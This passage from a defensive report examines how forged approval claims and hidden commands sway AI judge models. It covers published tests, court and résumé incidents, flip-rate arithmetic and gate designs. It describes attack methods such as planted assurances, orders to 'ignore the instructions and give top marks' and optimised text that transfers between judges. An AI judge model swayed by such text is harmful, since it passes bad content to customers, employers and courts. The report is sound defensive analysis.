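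The left side is the odds that a draft with the claim is acceptable. The right side is the odds before considering the claim, multiplied by the share of acceptable drafts that carry it divided by the share of unacceptable drafts that do.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of drafts of a certain kind are acceptable, and that a judge treats a claim of approval as ten times more likely to appear in an acceptable draft than in an unacceptable one. The starting odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The judge multiplies these by 10 and gets odds of 2.5, a probability of 71%. That would be reasonable if the claims came from an honest reviewer who seldom approved bad drafts.

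Suppose instead that the claims come from whoever wants a draft to pass, and that they appear in 5% of acceptable drafts and 40% of unacceptable ones. The ratio is 0.05 to 0.40, or 0.125, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to about 0.031 and the probability from 20% to about 3%. In 1,000 drafts, 10 of the 200 acceptable ones and 320 of the 800 unacceptable ones contain the claim, so only 10 of the 330 drafts with a claim deserve to pass. The judge that arrived at 71% raised its estimate when it should have lowered it.

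The judge cannot work out the right ratio from the draft, because the ratio depends on who sends such claims and why. The company could estimate it from past drafts that employees have checked, but the estimate may not stay accurate. Once people learn that a claim of approval helps bad drafts pass, more bad drafts will contain one. An author whose draft would pass anyway has less to gain from adding one.

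Marking down every draft with such a claim would punish honest drafts that mention a real review. It would also let a hostile customer spoil a good reply by getting the drafting model to repeat a suspicious sentence. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typical typed decision model tended to penalize whichever answer carried an invented citation. It chose the better answer 81% of the time when the worse one carried the citation, but only 41% of the time when the better one did. A safer rule for an unverified claim is to set the ratio to 1, which leaves the probability at 20% until the judge has assessed the draft's own content.

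Even a genuine earlier score may deserve little weight. If the same model gave the draft a 9 last week with the same criteria, it probably made the same mistakes it would make today. If the two evaluations always agree, the earlier score adds nothing to what the judge can find by reading the draft.

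## Estimating the risk from tests and known attempts

An operator most needs to know the flip rate, the share of items whose verdict changes when someone adds a forged approval and changes nothing else. If the customer-reply company adds a false 9 to 200 bad drafts and its judge passes 6 that it blocked before, the flip rate is 3%. Three detailed public tests come close to measuring this. Cloudflare tested false assurances that code was harmless. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested commands to give full marks, and *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested commands and optimised text. None tested a claim that an evaluator had already approved the item, so their figures only suggest which flip rates are plausible.

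### False assurances in malicious scripts

Cloudflare's researchers began with 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Just over half were phishing pages, and about a third ran proxy connections. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments into copies of each script, at random points between statements. The comments were written to assure AI reviewers that the code was safe, like those in the script Cloudflare had found in March 2026. Seven models then labelled each copy malicious or benign. Cloudflare does not name the models, but it describes three as frontier, or flagship, models and four as faster and cheaper.

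The experiment took 18,400 calls to the models. Seven models and 23 versions of each script account for 16,100 of these, and Cloudflare does not explain the rest. The table shows the percentage of malicious scripts that each model detected.

| Judge | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model 1 | 67 | 67 | 76 |
| Frontier model 2 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Frontier model 3 | 62 | 67 | 75 |
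| Cheaper model 1 | 90 | 67 | 72 |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65 | 75 | 91 |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59 | 65 | 72 |

With 20 comments, detection fell for only two of the seven models, and the average fell only slightly, from 68.0% to 67.4%. With 1,000 comments, five models caught more malicious scripts than with none. An earlier trial of 2,700 calls used short code excerpts with the assurances in one block at the top, and most of the cheaper models became more suspicious there too.

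Cheaper model 1 is a serious exception. Twenty comments cut its detection rate from 90% to 67%, so a company that relied on it would have let through 23 more malicious scripts in every 100. It was also the best detector without the comments, so an operator who chose a judge by its ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that false assurances affected most.

The test included no harmless scripts, which limits what the rises in detection show. A model that flagged every script with a thousand comments would score 100% on this test, but it would also block honest programmers who document their work at length. The percentages also don't show whether individual verdicts changed. Frontier model 1 caught 67 scripts in 100 both with and without 20 comments. Its verdicts may all have stayed the same, or it may have missed, say, five scripts it had caught before and caught five others it had missed.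 Cloudflare describes this model as immune to 20 comments, but its flip rate could still be above zero.

Cloudflare also concluded that a few comments work better than many. The models detected 67.3% of the scripts when there were no comments, but only 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. Detection rose to 77.0% when comments made up between 1% and 10% of the file, and to almost 99% when they made up more than half. Cloudflare's interpretation is that the judge is influenced by a subtle assurance but recognizes heavy repetition as a sign of an attack.

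File size probably explains much of this pattern. A handful of comments is less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models missed most of the malicious code in large files anyway. The next table compares scripts of similar size.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected, no comments | Detected, 1 comment | Detected, 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
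| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Even if the comments had no effect, a group in which 55% of the scripts were over 3 MB and the rest under 500 KB would have a detection rate of about 53% because of its mix of sizes. Size similarly explains the near-perfect detection of scripts full of comments, since most of those scripts must have been small. Among scripts of the same size, 20 comments changed the detection rate by between −7 and +5 percentage points, and the −7 is based on three scripts.

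The models caught few of the largest scripts to begin with, and adding 20 comments removed about three in ten of those detections. This fits the earlier finding that outside cues mostly affect close cases, because a judge that can barely find the malicious lines has little other evidence to use.

The language of the comments mattered for some models. With 1,000 comments, cheaper model 3 flagged 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. Frontier model 1 flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with Estonian, Chinese, Russian or Arabic ones. So an operator whose gate receives several languages can't assume that a test in English covers them all.

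### Commands hidden in papers

Wanjura and colleagues at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania asked models to grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The models gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of five criteria, for a total out of 10. The researchers set the standards so that most papers would score near the middle of the scale, leaving room for a hidden command to raise the total.

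Each paper had seven versions. One was unchanged, and the other six contained a command to award full marks, either as a single sentence or as a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end. The long paragraph also claimed authority over all earlier instructions. Each judge graded every version ten times, so each judge gave 1,440 grades for each kind of version.

The commands had little effect on the frontier models. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the average mark rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. Claude's marks barely changed in any condition, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly in some. Switching on GPT-5.2's reasoning made no practical difference.

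Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among them. The marks it gave rose by more than 10 percentage points when the long command was at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but the command had no effect at the end. Marks from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 points on average, with the largest increase when the long command was at the end.

You can't tell from an average rise how many items would pass a gate. GPT-4o mini's average rise of about 2 marks out of 10 could mean that every paper gained 2 marks, or that 40% of the papers gained 5 and the rest gained nothing. The customer-reply gate requires a 7, so a draft that deserves a 3 would stay blocked in the first case but get through 40% of the time in the second.

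The frontier models mentioned the hidden command in only 1.4% of their gradings, and GPT-4o mini never did. The frontier models mentioned the short command more often than the long one (2.3% against 0.6%), and nearly all their mentions were of commands placed in the middle of the paper. A judge can therefore resist thousands of attempts while its operator sees no sign of them.

The Wharton results may not carry over fully to forged approvals, because the long paragraph falsely claimed authority but didn't claim that anyone had already marked the paper. Developers train models to disregard orders in a document, and that training may help less against a forged approval, which gives no order. But a forged approval might also be less effective than a command, because it leaves the judge free to reach its own verdict. The results don't show which effect is larger.

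### Commands and optimised text against older judges

Maloyan and Namiot reported much higher success rates. They tested three small or medium-sized open models, along with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old when the paper appeared in April 2025. The judges worked on 50 items from each of four tasks: predicting which answers people prefer, rating responses to search queries, comparing chatbot answers, and reviewing code.

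The study compared four kinds of attack. The simplest was a plain order to ignore the instructions and give top marks. Two others added distracting or relevant-sounding text around the order, and the fourth used an automated search to optimise the text based on the judge's responses. An attack succeeded if it changed the score by at least 2 points or reversed a comparison. The table gives the results for the plain order and the optimised text, in percent.

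| Judge | Plain order: success | Plain order: verdict changed | Optimised text: success | Optimised text: verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5 | 41.2 | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 29.1 | 73.8 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1 | 43.2 | 58.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4 | 32.4 | 18.5 | 45.7 | 26.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 24.1 |

For a gate, changed verdicts matter more than successful attacks. Gemma-3-4B had the highest success rates in the table but changed fewer verdicts than the other open models, so its scores moved easily but often not far enough to change the verdict. The verdict figures are also hard to interpret, because Maloyan and Namiot define them as a share of attacks but introduce them as a measure of successful attacks. If they are shares of successful attacks, the plain order changed GPT-4's verdict in only about 6% of all attempts.

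The study probably overstates the risk from someone who can only submit an item, for two other reasons. First, the success rates for individual judges seem to combine attacks through the submitted content with attacks through the judge's own instructions, because their average lies between the averages for the two routes. Through the content alone, the plain order succeeded 42.3% of the time and the optimised text 53.2%. Second, the definition of success doesn't account for scores that would have changed by chance. This matters most for GPT-4 and Claude, which ran at their default settings, because the researchers turned off random variation in the open models.

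The plain order succeeded in 63.4% of attempts when the judge was predicting people's preferences, but in 38.9% when it was reviewing code. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that preferences are more subjective, so the judge has less to base its decision on. If so, the customer-reply gate is easier to fool when it judges tone than when it checks a refund against a written policy.

Groups of judges did better than the earlier discussion of shared errors would suggest. The plain order succeeded against 38.5% of committees of three models with the same design, but only 12.4% of committees of seven models with mixed designs. This may be because models differ more in how they respond to an order than in which ordinary items they find difficult. The paper lists only five judges, so it is unclear which models made up the committees of seven.

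### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the age of the models. A plain order succeeded against Claude 3 Opus in about 30% of Maloyan and Namiot's attempts, while a longer and more forceful one hardly affected the later Claude Opus 4.5 in the Wharton test. The two groups used different tasks and counted success differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the newer model is probably more resistant. Results from 2024, such as the four-word phrases that Raina and colleagues found, concern even older judges and are best treated as historical. Newer models have also since replaced the frontier models that the Wharton group tested.

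Size and price are less reliable guides. GPT-4o mini was both the smallest and the oldest model in the Wharton test, so either its size or its age could explain its weakness. Among Cloudflare's four cheaper models, 20 comments lowered detection for two and raised it for the other two. Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship model, still had a marked weakness.

A test can miss that weakness if it puts the command in the wrong place. Someone who put the command only at the end of each paper would have concluded that Gemini was safe and GPT-4o mini was not. Putting it only at the beginning would have revealed Gemini's weakness in the longer papers. The most effective placement depends on the model, and nobody has yet found a rule that predicts it.

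In the Wharton test, a long paragraph had more than twice the effect of a single sentence on frontier models and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini, but in Cloudflare's test, a thousand comments usually backfired. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a paragraph is a small part of a research paper, while a thousand comments can outweigh the code around them. The long paragraph also added the claim to authority, so its length may not be the reason it worked better than the sentence.

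The risk also depends on how much genuine material the judge reads. Gemini's weakness appeared mainly in the longer papers, and Cloudflare's models lost detections mainly in the largest scripts. Customer replies are short, so they are closer to Cloudflare's small scripts, where the models caught nearly everything with or without false assurances. These results are less reassuring for a gate that reads whole contracts or software packages.

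Finally, some attackers adapt to the judge. Cloudflare and the Wharton group wrote their texts in advance and did not revise them when a model resisted, so they measured the effect of simple attempts. Texts optimised by Maloyan and Namiot's automated search did better than the plain order against four of their five judges, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The optimised texts also got past filters more easily. A filter for command-like phrases missed 63.7% of them, compared with 32.1% of the plain orders.

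An attacker can benefit from such a search without access to the target judge. Maloyan and Namiot optimised text on open models and then tried it on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, where it succeeded 35.2% of the time, not far below the rates for text optimised directly on those two judges. Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the security company HiddenLayer used injected text to lower the confidence score of the judge in OpenAI's Guardrails, a toolkit for screening what AI agents receive and do. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that Unit 42 had achieved a 99% success rate against AI judges with optimised text, and that retraining on such examples could reduce the rate to near zero.

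Zero effect from a fixed text and 99% success from an adaptive search can therefore both be accurate. The fixed text represents an attacker who pastes in something found online, and the adaptive search represents one with time, skill and a way to observe the judge's responses. An operator has to decide which attacker it is likely to face. A forged approval in a customer's e-mail will usually be pasted text, but a seller of malicious software has good reason to run an adaptive search.

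### Attempts in real use

Most of the known attempts have been commands. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that hidden text addressed to AI reviewers came to light in July 2025 in preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. One preprint was withdrawn and replaced with a new version. Walsh also describes an analysis in which a researcher named Lin sorted the hidden text in 18 manuscripts into four types, from blunt commands to false evaluation criteria. The false criteria were similar to forged approvals because they misstated the rules for the review, but they included no claim that a reviewer had accepted the paper. No gate stopped these manuscripts from appearing, and people found the hidden text after they were already public. It remains unclear whether any AI reviewer gave a better review because of it.

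The best figures on frequency come from job applications. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* describes a study of 200,000 real résumés from a hiring platform, at least 1% of which contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The practice is growing quickly as tutorials and templates spread. The US staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that it had detected hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new system, though it put the share among all résumés at a single-digit percentage. Hidden text can also be a list of keywords for an ordinary search program, which may explain some of the gap between the two figures.

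Prompt injections in résumés tend to be commands or praise. The US law firm Mintz (2026) gives two examples. One is an order to return a glowing description of the candidate, and the other tells the model that the candidate is excellent and asks for praise. Neither includes a claim that a recruiter or another system has already assessed the person. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) presents real résumés written to make a model overestimate the applicant's qualifications. The Duke and ManpowerGroup figures count only the attempts that scanning software caught, and they don't show how many applicants gained an interview this way.

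In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute (about R$84,000, or US$16,000) and referred them to the bar over a hidden command in a petition. The command instructed the court's AI system to treat the petition lightly and not to challenge the attached documents, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. The court's AI tool, Galileu, identified the attempt and alerted the judge, according to a court notice in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Mondaq adds that Galileu flagged the passage before its language model processed the petition.

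The hidden command was probably unnecessary, since the other side never appeared and the court upheld part of the claim. An article from OAB-MT, the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, describes the ruling as the first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection in a court document. A month later, the bar association in Rondônia provisionally suspended another lawyer, who was under investigation for hiding commands in a petition (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). A judge had described the hidden text in that petition in a public decision.

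A similar attempt reached a Connecticut court that July. A man suing a healthcare company without a lawyer filed a motion containing hidden white text that asked any AI system to agree with him. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone at the court noticed unusual white space on the page. The court does not use AI to process filings, so there was no judge model to deceive. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the human judge still treated the attempt as misconduct and took away the man's right to file documents electronically. The man told Koebler that he had been auditing the court's systems.

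The Connecticut text was mainly a command. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, it also claimed that the ruling the plaintiff wanted was already due under the court's rules of practice. An AI reviewer that accepted this might have treated the decision as a formality. The claim still falls short of a forged approval, because it did not state that anyone had reviewed and granted the motion.

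Reporters at 404 Media, where Koebler works, later gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. ChatGPT decided against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, said that it had noticed and ignored them and that they gave it a reason to doubt the man's good faith. This is a single trial, and a model's explanation after a leading question is weak evidence of what influenced its decision. The result is consistent with the Wharton finding that a model may resist a command without mentioning it unless asked.

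Cloudflare's threat analysts noticed the March 2026 script during routine work tracking a surge in scripts for hiding internet traffic. As explained earlier, its false assurances did not amount to forged approvals. The clearest forged approval among these cases is the claim of compliance clearance in the scam advertisement Unit 42 described.

Finding one forged approval among so many commands does not show that forged approvals are rare, because a court clerk or a scanning program is more likely to notice a hidden order to an AI system than a visible sentence about an earlier review. The known attempts are also mostly failures or embarrassments, since someone who succeeds has no reason to publicise the attempt.

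### From published figures to one gate

An operator can combine the frequency of attempts with the flip rate to estimate how many bad items will get through:

$$H = N \times q \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of items that the gate handles in a month, $q$ is the share that deserve to fail and carry a forged approval, $f$ is the flip rate among those items, and $H$ is the expected number that pass because of the false claim. Suppose the customer-reply company handles 20,000 drafts a month and $q$ is 1%, so 200 drafts deserve to fail and carry a forged approval. If the judge gives the claim no weight, none of them go out because of it. If the flip rate is 1%, two do. If it is 23%, the net loss of detection that Cloudflare measured for its most affected model, 46 do.

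Both inputs are uncertain. The 1% in this example happens to match the Duke figure, but that figure counts hidden commands in all résumés, including those of well-qualified applicants. Job seekers also have a stronger motive than most people who write to customer service. Published flip rates range from roughly zero to nearly 100%. The choice of judge and the attacker's skill can change the estimate more than refining the arithmetic would.

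The formula also treats each attempt as a separate event, although an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent probability $f$ of success, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

With a flip rate of 2%, one attempt will probably fail, but 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Sending the same draft 50 times would help an attacker less, because a judge that rejects it once will usually reject it again. Varying the draft and the claim makes the attempts closer to independent.

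An attacker who learns which attempts passed can do even better by reusing the claim that worked. The flip rate for later items then depends on the most successful wording found so far, and may be far above the average for all the wordings tried. This matters most for a gate that answers at once and lets anyone submit, such as an automatic code reviewer. In the customer-reply gate, a hostile customer learns something from each reply, but only after the company has sent it.

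## Designing a gate that ignores approval claims

The customer-reply company can't stop people from sending it false claims, but it can lower the share that work and limit the damage when one does. Measures that limit the damage are usually more dependable because they don't rely on how a model reads a sentence.

### Pass rules and verdicts

The company already keeps its threshold of 7 in ordinary code, and the rest of the pass rule belongs there too. Suppose the judge returns separate scores for accuracy, tone and policy, and the program averages them. A draft that scores 9 for accuracy, 9 for tone and 3 for policy averages 7, so it passes with its forbidden refund promise even without a false claim of approval. If the program instead requires at least 7 on every criterion, the draft fails unless a false claim raises its policy score by at least four points.

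The program should take the verdict only from the field that the judge fills in. Jev, a typed decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, makes this easy. The developer defines the type of decision in advance, and Jev returns a choice from a list, a score, or the probability that the answer is yes (Kumari, *What is Jev?*, 2026). Its answer can't contain a sentence copied from the draft, so the program can't mistake a 9 quoted from the draft for the verdict. The draft can still shift the probabilities. An ordinary judge model gives much of the same protection if it has to answer in a fixed format with separate fields for score and justification, though it will sometimes break the format.

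*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the pass rule that TypeSafe recommends for screening messages. Jev answers four yes-or-no questions, each about one kind of harm, and rates the severity. In outline, the developer's code passes the message if every probability of harm is below 0.35, blocks it if any is 0.70 or higher, and otherwise sends it to a person for review. If the severity is 2 or more, the code blocks messages that would otherwise go to review. TypeSafe publishes the questions and thresholds, so attackers can read them, and the customer-reply company should assume that attackers will learn its rules too.

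The wording of the question also affects how easily an outsider can sway the answer. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) gave Jev a note in which an outside observer named a wrong answer. On a test that asks for an overall judgment of a long story, half of Jev's correct answers changed with the note, compared with about 4% without it. The note changed none of its correct answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. This supports the earlier suggestion that subjective judgments are easier to sway, so the company should ask narrow questions, such as whether a reply promises a refund outside the policy. The company then has more questions to write and maintain, and some qualities, such as tone, are harder to divide into narrow questions.

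### Limiting what the judge reads

The program should send the judge the text that the customer will see and drop comments, hidden formatting and the drafting model's notes, because a claim can't sway the judge if it never reaches it. Shorter input may also improve the judge's accuracy on ordinary drafts. According to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, irrelevant information makes Jev less accurate. But the company can cut too much. Liu and Gao found that their judge missed more flaws when they removed true reassurances.

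Wang and colleagues developed a stricter version of this idea, the Provenance Gate. It divides the text about a case into the original record, additions from authorised sources, and additions from everyone else. The gate's decision is

$$d_T = d(M(s_0 \oplus A,\ q))$$

where $s_0$ is the record, $A$ the authorised additions, $q$ the question, $M$ the model, and $d$ the step that turns the model's answer into a decision. The sign $\oplus$ means that the program appends one text to another. The unauthorised additions do not appear in the formula, so nothing in them can change $d_T$. The program also asks the model for a decision with all the text included. If the two decisions differ, it keeps $d_T$ and reports the difference.

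The Provenance Gate always works out $d_T$, which takes at most one extra query. If it skipped that query unless new text changed the decision, an attacker could exploit the gap. For example, a manager's authorised note should change a decision from "hold" to "send", but a hostile comment might push it back to "hold". The program would register no change, so it would never detect that the comment had cancelled the note.

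To test the gate, Wang and colleagues wrote outside comments that argued for a wrong answer without adding facts, giving orders or claiming authority. The comments changed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions. The Provenance Gate blocked all 75, along with all 225 successful attacks on five other models. This perfect score follows from the design, because the researchers attacked only questions that the model had already answered correctly. The gate goes back to the model's earlier answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

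The guarantee depends on correct labels for who wrote what, and on a model that gives the same answer to the same input, which Jev nearly always does. The guarantee fails if an attacker can write into the record or take over an authorised account. If an outsider points out a real mistake, the gate ignores it until an authorised person adopts the point. The gate also uses the model to check whether an authorised note changes the rule instead of the facts, and sends any that do to a person. In a test with 18 genuine updates, this check wrongly stopped none on Jev but 45.5% on the smallest model.

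The Provenance Gate can't remove the item being judged. It would protect the customer-reply company from a false approval in a note beside the draft, but the false score of 9 is inside the draft, and the judge can't score the draft without seeing it.

### Marking untrusted text

If the judge has to read untrusted text, the program can at least mark it. Wang and colleagues tried four ways to mark it on Jev. They first replayed the 75 successful comments they had written against the undefended Jev. Then they ran a new search against each defence on about 60 questions, so that the attack could adapt. The last column of the table gives Jev's accuracy with no attack. Without any defence, it was 219 out of 300.

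| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in successful attacks after adaptation | Correct answers out of 300, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the comments are unverified opinions | 55% | 30% | 220 |
| Markers before and after the comments | 57% | 30% | 214 |
| A marker in place of every space in the comments | 49% | 24% | 215 |
| Task repeated after the comments | 41% | 38% | 219 |

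Marking adds almost no overhead and stopped roughly half of the known attacks, but most of the defences lost about half of that protection against adapted attacks. The adaptive tests were single runs on few questions, so they don't show which of the four defences is best. Among the other models, replacing spaces worked best on three and worst on another, and the warning blocked only 2 of 57 attacks on one of them.

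*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing a defence on a fixed set of old attacks, which can make a weak defence look strong. It calls for tests by attackers who adapt, including human ones. A supplier's claim to block 95% of known prompt injections is therefore weak evidence that the product would stop an attacker who has studied it.

Marking might work better against forged approvals than against these comments, which argued a case. A forged approval misstates where a judgment came from, and a label that names the customer as the author directly contradicts it. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, presenting a false record as an unverified note restored most of the lost detection for three of the four judges. Nobody has published a test of marking against an attacker who forges approvals and adapts to the defense.

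### Training the judge

Training a model to rank instructions by source (an "instruction hierarchy") may help less against forged approvals than against commands. Results on Jev suggest the gap can be large. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which Wu and Lim steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions with explicit commands, while the comments Wang and colleagues wrote changed 34.7% of its correct decisions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Wu and Lim counted only changes to the answer the attacker wanted, while Wang and colleagues counted any wrong answer and allowed many attempts per question. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a supplier's figures on commands as evidence about forged approvals.

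Retraining the judge on attack examples can address the false report itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, calls this promising and recommends combining it with defences outside the model. One method trains the judge on successful attacks, and another on pairs of manipulated and cleaned-up code. The near-zero attack success rate Unit 42 found after retraining, mentioned earlier, is encouraging, but those attacks used optimised text.

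For forged approvals, the company could pair each draft with a copy that contains a claim of approval and train the judge to give both the same score. The pairs should include good drafts as well as bad ones, because if only bad drafts carried the claim, the judge would learn to penalize the claim, with the drawbacks described earlier. The company also has to control where the examples come from, because an attacker who can add examples to the training data can teach the judge a hidden weakness. Customers of a hosted model often can't retrain it.

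A model built for safety checks isn't necessarily safer. Li and colleagues tested two Meta classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, with a false statement that the item being checked was a training example. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the phishing e-mails it had previously caught. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2 flag more prompt injections.

### Adding a different kind of judge

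Because judges have different weaknesses, a second one can catch what the first misses. In Li and colleagues' test of how judges screen harmful requests, one type of added sentence got past 9% of Jev's blocks but more than half of the blocks by two GPT models. The company gains most from a second judge if a draft must pass both, since an attacker then needs one text that sways both. If a false 9 sways each judge 10% of the time, it gets past the pair 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 10% when they fail on the same drafts. Judges also share the weaknesses described earlier, so the company should measure this joint rate rather than assume it is 1%.

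The drawback is more false alarms. Jev flagged 27% of the harmless requests in this study, and the ordinary language models flagged between 9% and 17%. A gate that blocked every request flagged by either Jev or the strictest of these models would block between 27% and 44% of the harmless requests, depending on how often the two flagged the same ones. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so everyday messages should cause fewer false alarms.

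### Checks and permissions behind the judge

According to Educated Guesswork's *ai security policy* (2026), current best practice is to assume that a model will misbehave when it reads outside text and to limit the damage it can do. For the customer-reply company, the main damage is an unauthorised promise of money. The drafting model could leave refunds out of its text and instead enter the order number and amount in a form. The program would insert a standard refund sentence only if the order system contained an approved refund, or a signed record of one, for that order. It could also hold any draft whose free text mentions a refund or a sum of money.

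These checks work however high the judge's score is, but they cover only the faults the company has thought of, and someone has to update them when the policy changes. An honest reply that explains why the customer can't have a refund would also wait for an employee, unless the company supplies a standard sentence for that case as well.

The company should also restrict what the program can do after a pass. The program that sends replies doesn't need access to the payment system, so a false claim that gets a promise sent to a customer shouldn't also be able to trigger a payment. Limiting replies per customer would slow down someone trying one wording after another. CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, similarly restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adapts it for large companies without changing the underlying models.

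### When the judge fails or is unsure

A missing or unreadable verdict should leave the draft on hold, as explained earlier, and the same goes for a timeout or an outage. The harder decision is what to do with a valid verdict that the judge gives with little confidence. For a choice among $n$ options, Jev reports

$$c = \frac{n\,p_{\max} - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest option. If Jev has to choose between "send" and "hold" and puts 90% on "send", the confidence is (2 × 0.9 − 1) / 1 = 0.8. An even split gives 0.

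Low confidence can expose an attack. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, text that played down the severity of a request weakened 19 of Jev's 79 flags, and seven of those requests passed. Jev's confidence was low in all seven cases, so a rule that refers low-confidence decisions to a person would have covered them. An ordinary judge can also state its confidence, but Li and colleagues consider a stated figure weaker evidence than the probabilities the model assigns as it generates its answer.

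Wang and colleagues got a less favourable result. They sent a decision to human review if its confidence was below 0.8 or, for a yes-or-no question, if the probability of a yes was between 0.4 and 0.6. The rule caught 48 of the 75 successful attacks, so Jev was confidently wrong in the other 27. The rule also sent 26% of Jev's correct decisions to review when there was no attack. At that rate, the customer-reply company would have to review 5,200 of its 20,000 monthly drafts, which would take 260 hours at three minutes each.

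An attacker can also fill the review queue with doubtful but harmless drafts. When this happens, the company should keep drafts waiting until someone reviews them. If it released them automatically after a day, an attacker could get a bad draft out by keeping the reviewers busy.

### Whether typed decisions solve the problem

Jev removes the problem of misread verdicts and has resisted most explicit commands. But its input is still text, and forged approvals in that text can stop it from flagging content it should flag. The larger studies described earlier did not test this directly, but Li and colleagues did. They forged the result of a moderation check, the verdict of an earlier moderation service, and several other fields. The table shows the share of Jev's correct flags that each forgery removed.

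| False claim | Harmful requests | Phishing e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| A moderation check cleared the item | 0% | 19% |
| An earlier moderation service cleared it | 0% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 29% |

Forged fields that only claimed authority, without stating a verdict, did not have this effect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the kind of question. A harmful request matches a listed hazard, but no single feature proves that an e-mail is phishing, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links and tone together. Jev was also weaker on phishing without any forgery, catching 62% of the phishing e-mails, compared with 77–81% for three GLM models from China. The percentages in the last column therefore represent only about 12 to 18 e-mails.

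A customer reply needs an overall judgment too, so the phishing results are probably the better guide. In the earlier example, 200 bad drafts a month carry a forged approval. With flip rates of 19% to 29%, between 38 and 58 of them would go out.

Two security companies reached similar conclusions in October 2026. Datadog's study *Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026) showed that fake policies can steer Jev's decisions and get past a check on risky tool use in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents. HiddenLayer used outside content to divert a web-browsing agent that relied on Jev, as Baba Aissa reported in *« Sous le capot, ce sont des LLM »* (2026).

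Jev's speed helps attackers as well as operators. It answered in 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 24 seconds for the ordinary judges, and Li and colleagues' adaptive search ran about eight times faster against it. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with Jev and 11 of 50 with GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev would be a sensible, cheap way for the customer-reply company to get a clean verdict, but it needs the same checks behind it as any other judge.

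### The cost of screening for claims

The company could also look for claims of approval before the judge reads anything, much as the Brazilian court's tool caught a hidden command in a petition. Such a screen looks cheap until someone has to deal with the alerts. Suppose a large gate handles 10,000 items a day, of which 10 contain a forged approval. The screen detects 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of honest items. It catches 9 of the 10 forgeries and flags about 200 of the 9,990 honest items, so only 9 of its 209 alerts are real. In general,

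$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,a}$$

where $p$ is the share of items with a forgery, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. With $p$ = 0.001, $d$ = 0.9 and $a$ = 0.02, the answer is 4.3%. If an employee spends three minutes on each alert, the screen creates more than ten hours of work a day, nearly all of it on honest items. Employees who find that 95 alerts in 100 are false may also stop reading them carefully.

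Even catching all 10 forgeries would hardly help, because fewer than 5% of the screen's alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. For 99% to be real, it would have to fall to about one in 110,000 honest items.

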